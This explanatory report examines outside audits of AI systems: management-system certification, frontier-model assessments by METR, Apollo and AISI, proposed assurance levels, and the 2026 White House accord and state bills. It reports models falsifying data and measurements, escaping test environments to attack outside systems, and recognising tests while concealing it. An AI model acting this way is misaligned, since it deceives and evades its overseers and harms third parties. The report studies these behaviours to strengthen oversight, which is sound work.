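The crosswalk has no entry on outside audits of AI systems. The closest is the entry on the organisation's internal audit programme. For MAP 4.2, the crosswalk lists technical documentation and suppliers. It lists event logs and data provenance under other outcomes, mostly in the Measure function, so a company using it to answer the questions under MAP 4.2 would have to look elsewhere for the logs.

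A certified company has not necessarily done everything NIST recommends, even though all 72 of the framework's outcomes have at least one match, because a match can be loose. For example, MEASURE 2.11 calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The crosswalk matches it with two parts of the standard, on assessing a system's impact on people and on society. A company could assess those impacts thoughtfully and in writing without calculating an impact ratio. The table also contains a few slips, such as giving the same section of the draft two different titles, so a company should check the standard itself before relying on an entry.

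Certifiers count certification as a third-party audit, so a certified company has let outsiders examine some of its records. That supports answering "yes" when asked whether independent third parties can audit the organisation. But the Playbook's question is about the AI system, and the company may still refuse to let a customer's auditor test it.

### Whether certificates reward paperwork

Critics say audits of management processes reward companies for good paperwork. Epic had tested its sepsis model with customers and documented the results, so an auditor who checked only whether Epic had and followed a validation procedure might have found nothing wrong. The model's weak performance at Michigan Medicine showed up only in patients' outcomes.

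But a review of procedures can catch problems that a test of the software misses. Northeastern's team did not audit the adverse impact tests that pymetrics' own instructions required. An assessor working to ISO/IEC 42001 could have picked some positions and asked for the results of those tests. The assessor would have recorded any missing results as a nonconformity and asked what pymetrics had done about any poor ones.

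Good records also make later tests possible. In Buenos Aires, a competent assessor would probably have noticed at the first visit that the police's facial recognition system lacked proper logs. Catching such gaps early is a strong argument for the standard, but a much weaker one for relying on the certificate alone. Certification audits also give an outsider at least some access to the organization. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators* notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their software.

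The argument for process audits depends on assessors doing the work properly. In Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, a Schellman representative says, "We're not check-the-box auditors." *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from the compliance firm RISCPoint, compares the SOC 2 market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after auditing the energy company Enron. The comparison is dramatic, and RISCPoint has a commercial reason to criticise rivals, but it is not alone in its concern. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' work how to identify risks to quality in SOC 2 examinations.

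An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the refund assistant would give the shoe shop good reason to expect that the vendor keeps decision logs. The shop's auditor would still need separate permission to read them.

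## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

The shoe shop's auditor would probably find the model company's records the hardest to get. A small customer has little influence over a company that builds frontier models. The most serious risks from these models, such as helping criminals break into computer networks, would also never show up in refund logs. In 2025 and 2026, outside assessors began to check what frontier developers say about these risks. Developers took part voluntarily, and most of the work came before the White House accord of September 2026, in which developers pledged to hire outside auditors.

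### Who examines frontier models

METR and Apollo Research are small research organisations that specialise in testing AI models. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

Tests can measure a model's capabilities, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw, or its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research's 2025 *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests of propensities. In test scenarios before its release, GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid a regulatory violation, though it was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3.

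According to the UK government, AISI tests leading systems before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI together tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended Britain's voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation. Testing also carries risks. In 122 of AISI's cyber test runs in July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and some reached real systems, although AISI found no resulting harm.

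METR also reviews the reports in which developers argue that their models are safe enough. In October 2026 it published the results of a three-week examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring, for which two researchers had deep access.

### METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning actions that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might take on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

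METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how METR checked this argument. On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report. It also shared a draft review by its own stress-testing team and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, Anthropic revised its report, and METR submitted the finished review for approval on 4 March.

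METR needed Anthropic's approval to publish its review because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to get rid of in future reviews. A veto makes it hard to judge assessors by their published work, since the harshest reviews might never appear. Anthropic had let METR announce that this review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never come out.

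METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for goals the developer did not intend, might not be sensitive enough because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ended up believing that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

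Access to Anthropic's staff improved the review. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

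The review came too late to affect the model's release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An assessor working before release would not have that evidence.

This was METR's second review of this kind. In the first, which covered a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees. Later in 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic does not get an outside review of every report. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the August 2026 report but had not done so.

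### Apollo and AISI test GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which summarises tests by Apollo and AISI.

Apollo had three days for its assessment, including two with high-volume access to a near-final version of Astra and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. In one of them, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would do.

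By the rule of three, 20,000 runs without a false label put the rate of false labels below about 0.015%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Apollo had so little time and Astra's reasoning so often referred to being tested.

AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code into open-source software. The rate fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In a separate test, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging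 AI safety research unprompted.

OpenAI's summaries do not give the confidentiality terms for either test or the length of AISI's test. Readers also have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the assessors found. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually negotiate contracts with outside assessors case by case and keep them confidential, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements.

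### Changing systems, internal use and small budgets

As with the refund assistant, a good test result can quickly go out of date. Within four weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had expanded the system card to cover two related models and "dots", a new product made up of always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents may meet situations that Apollo's six settings did not include, even though the underlying model is the same.

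Tests before public release can also come too late for risks inside the company. OpenAI's staff were using Astra before its launch, and OpenAI had introduced safety tests that a model must pass before wider internal use. An assessor who sees only the public product will miss any models that are never released or that run internally with fewer safeguards than the public version.

Test results also depend on the computing power available. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model if they rely on low-budget tests. A model that fails to break into a network in ten attempts might succeed in a thousand, and a criminal group may be able to pay for more attempts than the assessor can.

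### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. This is a problem for auditors because the model may then behave differently than it would with real users. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic and two outside groups had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests.

In 2026, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, according to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. At one high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting.

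A low rate of mentioning tests isn't necessarily reassuring. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that Sol might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. Anthropic (2026) investigated the same problem in the system card for Opus 4.6. The model mentioned tests less than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. Zvi quotes the passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

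A simple calculation shows how much this unspoken awareness could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, and that it recognises a share *a* of all tests. Then:

rate of misbehaviour in real use = rate in tests ÷ (1 − *a*)

If the rate in tests is 0.17%, as in Apollo's labelling task, and the model recognises 41.1% of tests, the rate in real use would be 0.17% ÷ 0.589, or about 0.29%, which is still low. But if the model recognises 99% of tests and usually doesn't mention it, the rate in real use would be 17%. There is no evidence that Astra behaves this way, but Apollo's results alone can't rule it out, and running the same test more times would not help.

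Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If it attacked outside targets only because it had identified them as fake, the 12% figure would overstate the danger. However, AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. AISI is running more experiments on this question.

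OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by starting from real conversations and having the new model write the next step. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 classified 99.72% of OpenAI's older tests as tests, but only 5.12% of these simulations. It misclassified about the same share of real conversations (5.38%) as tests.

The method worked less well for Astra. OpenAI ran it on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% for the original conversations. But the originals came from several models, so OpenAI puts more weight on another measure. It asked an AI judge to pick the real conversation from each pair, and the judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and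 the gap was similar when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test.

These simulations are better evidence than invented scenarios, but OpenAI ran them itself. An outside assessor would need access to real conversations to repeat them, which raises the same privacy problems as the shoe shop's logs.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for going beyond tests of single models. It calls for auditors to have deep but secure access to non-public information, so that they can check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Its 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo, who know the work well but whose organisations could benefit from more demand for audits.

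The audits would cover four types of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harms that arise from how people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence

The main argument for auditing the whole company is that an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the overall risk. The paper calls this an "abstraction error". One cause is the configuration drift described earlier, where the system around a model changes after the test. An auditor might examine a safe public chatbot and miss an internal tool with much broader permissions. Safe components can also be dangerous in combination, for example when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and sends them from several accounts. Good safeguards on the public product don't help if thieves can copy the model's weights.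 At least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

Auditors would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. A large amount of unexplained computing in the hardware records could mean that the company has trained a model it did not disclose. To examine governance, auditors would find out who can approve or stop a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

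### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. A higher level does not mean that the company is safer, because an auditor could conclude with high confidence that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Main access | Confidence in the conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its chain of thought, and some internal documents | Some confidence that there are no glaring problems, but heavy reliance on the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
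| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial view of the models' internals, safety documents, samples of logs, records of computing use, and interviews with staff | Mostly based on direct evidence, but only for the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very likely to be correct unless the company uses sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
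| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's hardware, and inspections at short notice | Should hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

If a developer claims that its safeguards stop people from using its models for serious cyberattacks, an AAL-1 audit might have a small team spend three weeks trying to get one system to help with such an attack. If the team failed, it could report finding no evidence of the danger in that time, but it could say little about the developer's other models.

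At AAL-2, the auditors would repeat some of the developer's tests to see whether it had reported the results honestly. They would also read the release records, ask staff whether they followed the rules in practice, and check that the tested model was the one customers used. This should reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but it could miss a problem in an area the auditors did not sample, or a model the developer had hidden.

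At AAL-3, the auditors could examine any model or decision, including those for internal use, and would follow major training runs and releases as they happened. They would compare the developer's computing records with its known projects to look for hidden ones. Several accredited auditors would take part, and an oversight body could inspect their work.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer may be trying to deceive everyone, for instance by secretly running a copy of the model without safeguards. Several teams would inspect the hardware independently, and employees could earn a reward for reporting undisclosed computing. The paper suggests that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

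The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026. With enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but the authors are very uncertain about both dates.

### How current practice compares

According to the paper, full frontier audits did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and the best assessments had reached AAL-1. It lists METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first at that level. Most assessors had no more access than ordinary users, and those who tested models before release rarely got more than a few weeks. Some faced software faults, strict query limits, or a model that changed during the test. The authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

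METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report also seems closest to AAL-1. The review covered an unredacted safety argument, the sort of document an auditor would see at AAL-2 under the paper's scheme, but METR had only three weeks and relied heavily on Anthropic's answers. Apollo had three days with Astra, less time than even an AAL-1 audit would involve. Apollo was right to be cautious about its findings, and a company that advertised such a test as an audit would be overstating it.

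### Keeping an audit up to date

The paper proposes checking each part of a company as often as it is likely to change. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents when they happen. Automated monitoring would check deployed systems for changes in behaviour.

Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards. If one of those conditions changed, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor reviewed it again. Anthropic's sabotage report already does a basic version of this by listing claims that must stay true for its assessment to apply to later models. METR wanted Anthropic to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage.

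One difficulty is deciding which changes are big enough to warrant a review, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on this. If every small update triggered a review, auditors could not keep up, but a strict limit on reviews would let small changes add up to a different system.

### Independence from the developer

The paper does not count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it is separate from the product teams. Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other industries often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but the authors suspect this would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers.

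An auditor's fee should not depend on the result. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor may be lenient with a developer in the hope of getting access to its next model. At AAL-3 and above, the paper would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Auditors should also choose their own methods and be free to widen an audit if they find something unexpected. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft but should not have undue influence on the findings. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic's right to veto METR's review would not fit this approach.

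The paper calls for a body to enforce these rules, with the power to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

### Objections and replies

Developers worry that deep access could expose their model weights to theft. Besides on-site work, the paper suggests monitored devices and giving each auditor only part of the sensitive material. In one pilot, Anthropic and AISI used secure hardware to run tests without revealing either side's confidential information, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has worked with specialists on a matrix that matches types of access to their risks, and on ways to reduce those risks. The security objection is strong against AAL-3, which requires full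 access to every model, but much weaker against AAL-1, which needs only queries and a limited set of documents.

The cost estimates in the table are very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. It predicts that automation will make audits cheaper, but that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow. For the largest developers, staff time and release delays may matter more than the fee. Small companies are in a harder position, and the paper accepts that some start-ups might abandon products because they can't afford even a basic audit. It proposes reserving the expensive levels for the most serious risks.

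Qualified people are also scarce. The paper estimates that only a few hundred work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier models. It puts METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20, while AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. The paper suggests that lead auditors hire specialist subcontractors and that academic researchers get extra training. It says this would probably be enough for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not for the highest level at every developer. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further, because many experts own shares in the companies they would audit.

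The paper concedes that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist, which may be the hardest objection to answer. It proposes that auditors start with regulations, international standards and the developer's own commitments, and that experts fill the gaps. But developers' commitments are often vague or set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk, so a company could pass an audit against its own policy while taking risks that outsiders would reject. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, since it lets companies set their own criteria for passing.

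METR's review suggests one way to make progress before common criteria exist. METR asked Anthropic to state which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, specifically enough that a test could prove the statement wrong. For example, if a developer claimed that its model could not complete a certain type of week-long task without help, an auditor could check by giving the model several such tasks.

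## The White House accord and state bills that call for outside auditors

METR, Apollo and the government institutes could examine frontier models only because the developers gave them access. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Donald Trump that they would each bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump posted on Truth Social and which consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. Legislators in California and New York had already spent two years trying to make a similar duty law, with little success.

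Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability, but the accord is about models that companies train and deploy now. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the new name in official documents. He had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

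### The signatories and the four layers

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. xAI belongs to SpaceX, and the White House now lists SpaceX as the signatory. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

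Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
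3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The part about hacking follows several incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their environments.

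On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, it is a good argument for the third and fourth layers. An internal team can find a problem and still fail to persuade the executives it works for, whereas an outside auditor who reports to independent directors has another way to get the company to act.

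### What the outsider is supposed to check

The accord calls for each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator on independent assessments of whether its control and monitoring systems operate as intended, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

Allowing either an auditor or an evaluator makes the commitment easier to meet, because an evaluator could measure how often a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent without judging the result against any standard.

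The words "as intended" also let the company set the standard, a weakness that ISO/IEC 42001 shares. Suppose a developer builds a monitor to catch agents that try to log in to outside systems, and intends it to catch 90% of attempts. If an auditor stages 200 attempts and the monitor catches 184, or 92%, it works as intended even though it misses 8%. If the developer never connected the monitor to its training runs, the auditor could still reach the same favourable conclusion, because the developer didn't intend the monitor to cover them.

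This wording can reasonably be defended, because no accepted standard exists for how well a frontier developer should monitor its agents, and a company's own targets at least give an auditor a starting point. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so later audits might use a common standard, though the audited companies would be the ones writing it.

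METR's examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring is probably the closest existing example of what the third layer describes. If OpenAI commissioned the same examination again, it could plausibly count towards the accord.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines. On 3 December, the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The White House published the resulting commitments that evening. Stan (2026) lists them by date in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

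| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

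Under these dates, the auditor may start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to collect records and learn how the systems work. It could also advise on the standards, but it would later be judging controls it had helped design.

At its first meeting, the board committee is more likely to discuss a plan for an audit than the results of one, unless the company already has an assessor at work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 31 days before the deadline for that meeting, and METR needed three weeks just to review one Anthropic report. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold the meeting by the deadline.

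The December wording differs from the accord's. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This could mean watching the models continuously, a much bigger job than assessing whether a company's controls work, or it could be loose drafting. The December statement also omits the word "evaluator" but doesn't withdraw the option in the accord.

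The Reuters report names no auditor for any of the six companies. Several already work with outside assessors, so some may extend an existing contract.

### What the companies can still decide for themselves

TechSpot notes that each company can apparently choose its own evaluator. The accord calls for independence but does not define it, so a company could hire a large accounting firm, a research group such as METR, or a consultancy that gets most of its income from that company.

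For audits of company accounts, US law addresses part of this problem by making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Under the accord, a board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the accord doesn't specify who hires the auditor or who can dismiss it. If the chief executive does both, the auditor has a reason to keep the chief executive happy. A company that wanted a more credible audit could give the committee both powers without waiting for the accord to change.

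The company also decides the scope of the audit. An auditor might examine one public chatbot or every model the company trains, including those used only by its own staff. The incidents that led to the accord happened in test environments, so an audit limited to released products would miss the most relevant systems.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor could still be working when the company releases its next model. The accord doesn't make a release conditional on an audit.

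Companies don't have to publish the findings. They have good reasons to keep parts of a report confidential, since a list of ways to evade a monitor would help an attacker. But a company could publish the auditor's name, the systems it examined, its level of access and its overall conclusion without revealing much. If companies publish nothing, outsiders can't tell a three-day test from a six-month audit.

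After a bad finding, the internal team and the board committee are both supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problem. The accord sets no deadline for the repair and creates no penalty, and the company doesn't have to pause the model or tell the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

Other laws might give the promise some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long used that power against firms that break their published privacy policies. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would risk legal action. A case against a company whose audit was shallow would be much harder to bring, because the accord doesn't define a proper audit.

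### Criticism from an audit firm and the case for the accord

Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, welcomes the accord but argues that it has a critical gap because it sets no rules on who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

Desai is most concerned about findings that the developer doesn't want to hear. Suppose an assessor reports a serious security flaw, and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. If the assessor gives in, the board committee sees a softened report and has no reason to order a repair, so a weakness in the third layer causes the fourth to fail.

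She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, published methods, and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. Reports should also state what the assessor left out. She thinks the work requires both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence.

Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The accord itself clearly shows the gap Desai describes, but Schellman's interest is a reason for caution about the remedy. Strict qualifications based on accounting or certification could exclude small research groups that know the most about frontier models and have never sought accreditation. Disclosing conflicts and scope would carry less of that risk, and companies could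 start now.

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a way to earn public trust. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

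The better argument for the accord is its speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas a California bill discussed below would not have required audits until 2030. A voluntary promise also lets companies and auditors try different methods before legislators require one. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

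An audit can improve a company's controls even if the results stay private, but it then gives the public little reason for confidence. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had already made a voluntary promise to the Biden White House that independent experts would take part in testing their systems before release. The 2026 accord goes further by covering a company's controls and involving its board.

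### How state measures treat outside audits

State legislators have tried requiring an audit, rewarding one and making companies disclose whether they used outsiders. The table compares five measures.

| Measure | Treatment of outside audits | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Required every year | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of any outside assessment; legislators dropped a yearly audit | Signed 29 September 2025; took effect 1 January 2026 |
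| California SB 813 | Rewarded with some protection from lawsuits | Introduced in 2025; did not pass that year |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure; legislators dropped a yearly audit | Signed December 2025; start date 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | Optional; companies that follow NIST's framework get a legal advantage | Signed May 2024; start postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026 |

SB 1047 came closest to requiring outside audits. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill's safety requirements. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, and its report would have listed any violations and assessed the developer's internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted copy and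 shown the full report to the state's attorney general on request. A state agency would have written binding rules for the auditors.

The bill therefore settled most of the questions that the accord leaves open. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was to basing a law on the size and cost of models, not to the audits. He argued that such a law could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

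SB 53 was the more modest successor. A July 2025 version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The signed law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess both those risks and its safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could probably comply by disclosing that.

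SB 53 could still make the accord more enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic or Google wrote a yearly outside audit into its California framework, skipping the audit could become a violation of state law. The fine would be small for them, roughly the cost of one audit at the second of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The attorney general would also have a reason to ask for the company's records.

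A company's lawyers would see this risk too, and they might advise it to describe its auditor vaguely or not at all. Whether the signatories mention their new auditors in these frameworks in 2027 will help show how firmly they mean to keep the promise.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. An early version required large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit, but the version that passed in June 2025 required only that developers review their own safety protocols each year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. It also provides for an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, whose staff will be able to question what developers disclose. Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, the act concerns catastrophic risks.

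SB 813 was meant to make audits attractive to companies. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI developers or their products. Supporters of this approach now often call such bodies independent verification organisations. A certified developer would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

Supporters of this model argue that private specialists can revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law, and that protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to pay for a serious examination. But a developer that mainly wants the protection will look for the body that certifies most easily, and each body has a reason to be lenient because it needs paying clients. Much the same happened with the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial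 crisis. SB 813 would have let the attorney general withdraw approval from a lax body, so the scheme would have depended on state officials who could recognise poor work. A mistaken certificate might also have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

The Colorado AI Act, as signed in 2024, instead covers AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers would have to assess the system's impact every year, using either their own staff or an outsider.

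The act gives NIST's voluntary framework some legal weight. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed the framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equivalent. The Playbook's audit questions could then matter in court, since a company's written answers would be evidence of how it had used the framework, though a "yes" without supporting logs would probably not help much.

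These provisions may not last. Legislators postponed the act's start date in 2025, and in March 2026 a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis proposed replacing it with a narrower law. A company that hopes to rely on the defence will need to check the current text.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Some in Washington want to prevent states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

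Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as protection from the cost of complying with varying state laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. It also threatened some states' federal broadband funding and criticised Colorado's act by name.

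An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply until a court strikes the law down or Congress overrides it. But the order can discourage states from passing new laws, and a legislature that expects a federal lawsuit may drop the provisions that companies dislike most. Legislators removed the audit requirements from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before Trump signed the order, so it can't have caused those two decisions.

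The White House (2026) has also proposed a national policy framework for AI, in which it asks Congress to override state AI laws that place undue burdens on companies. The framework was still a proposal on 1 July 2026.

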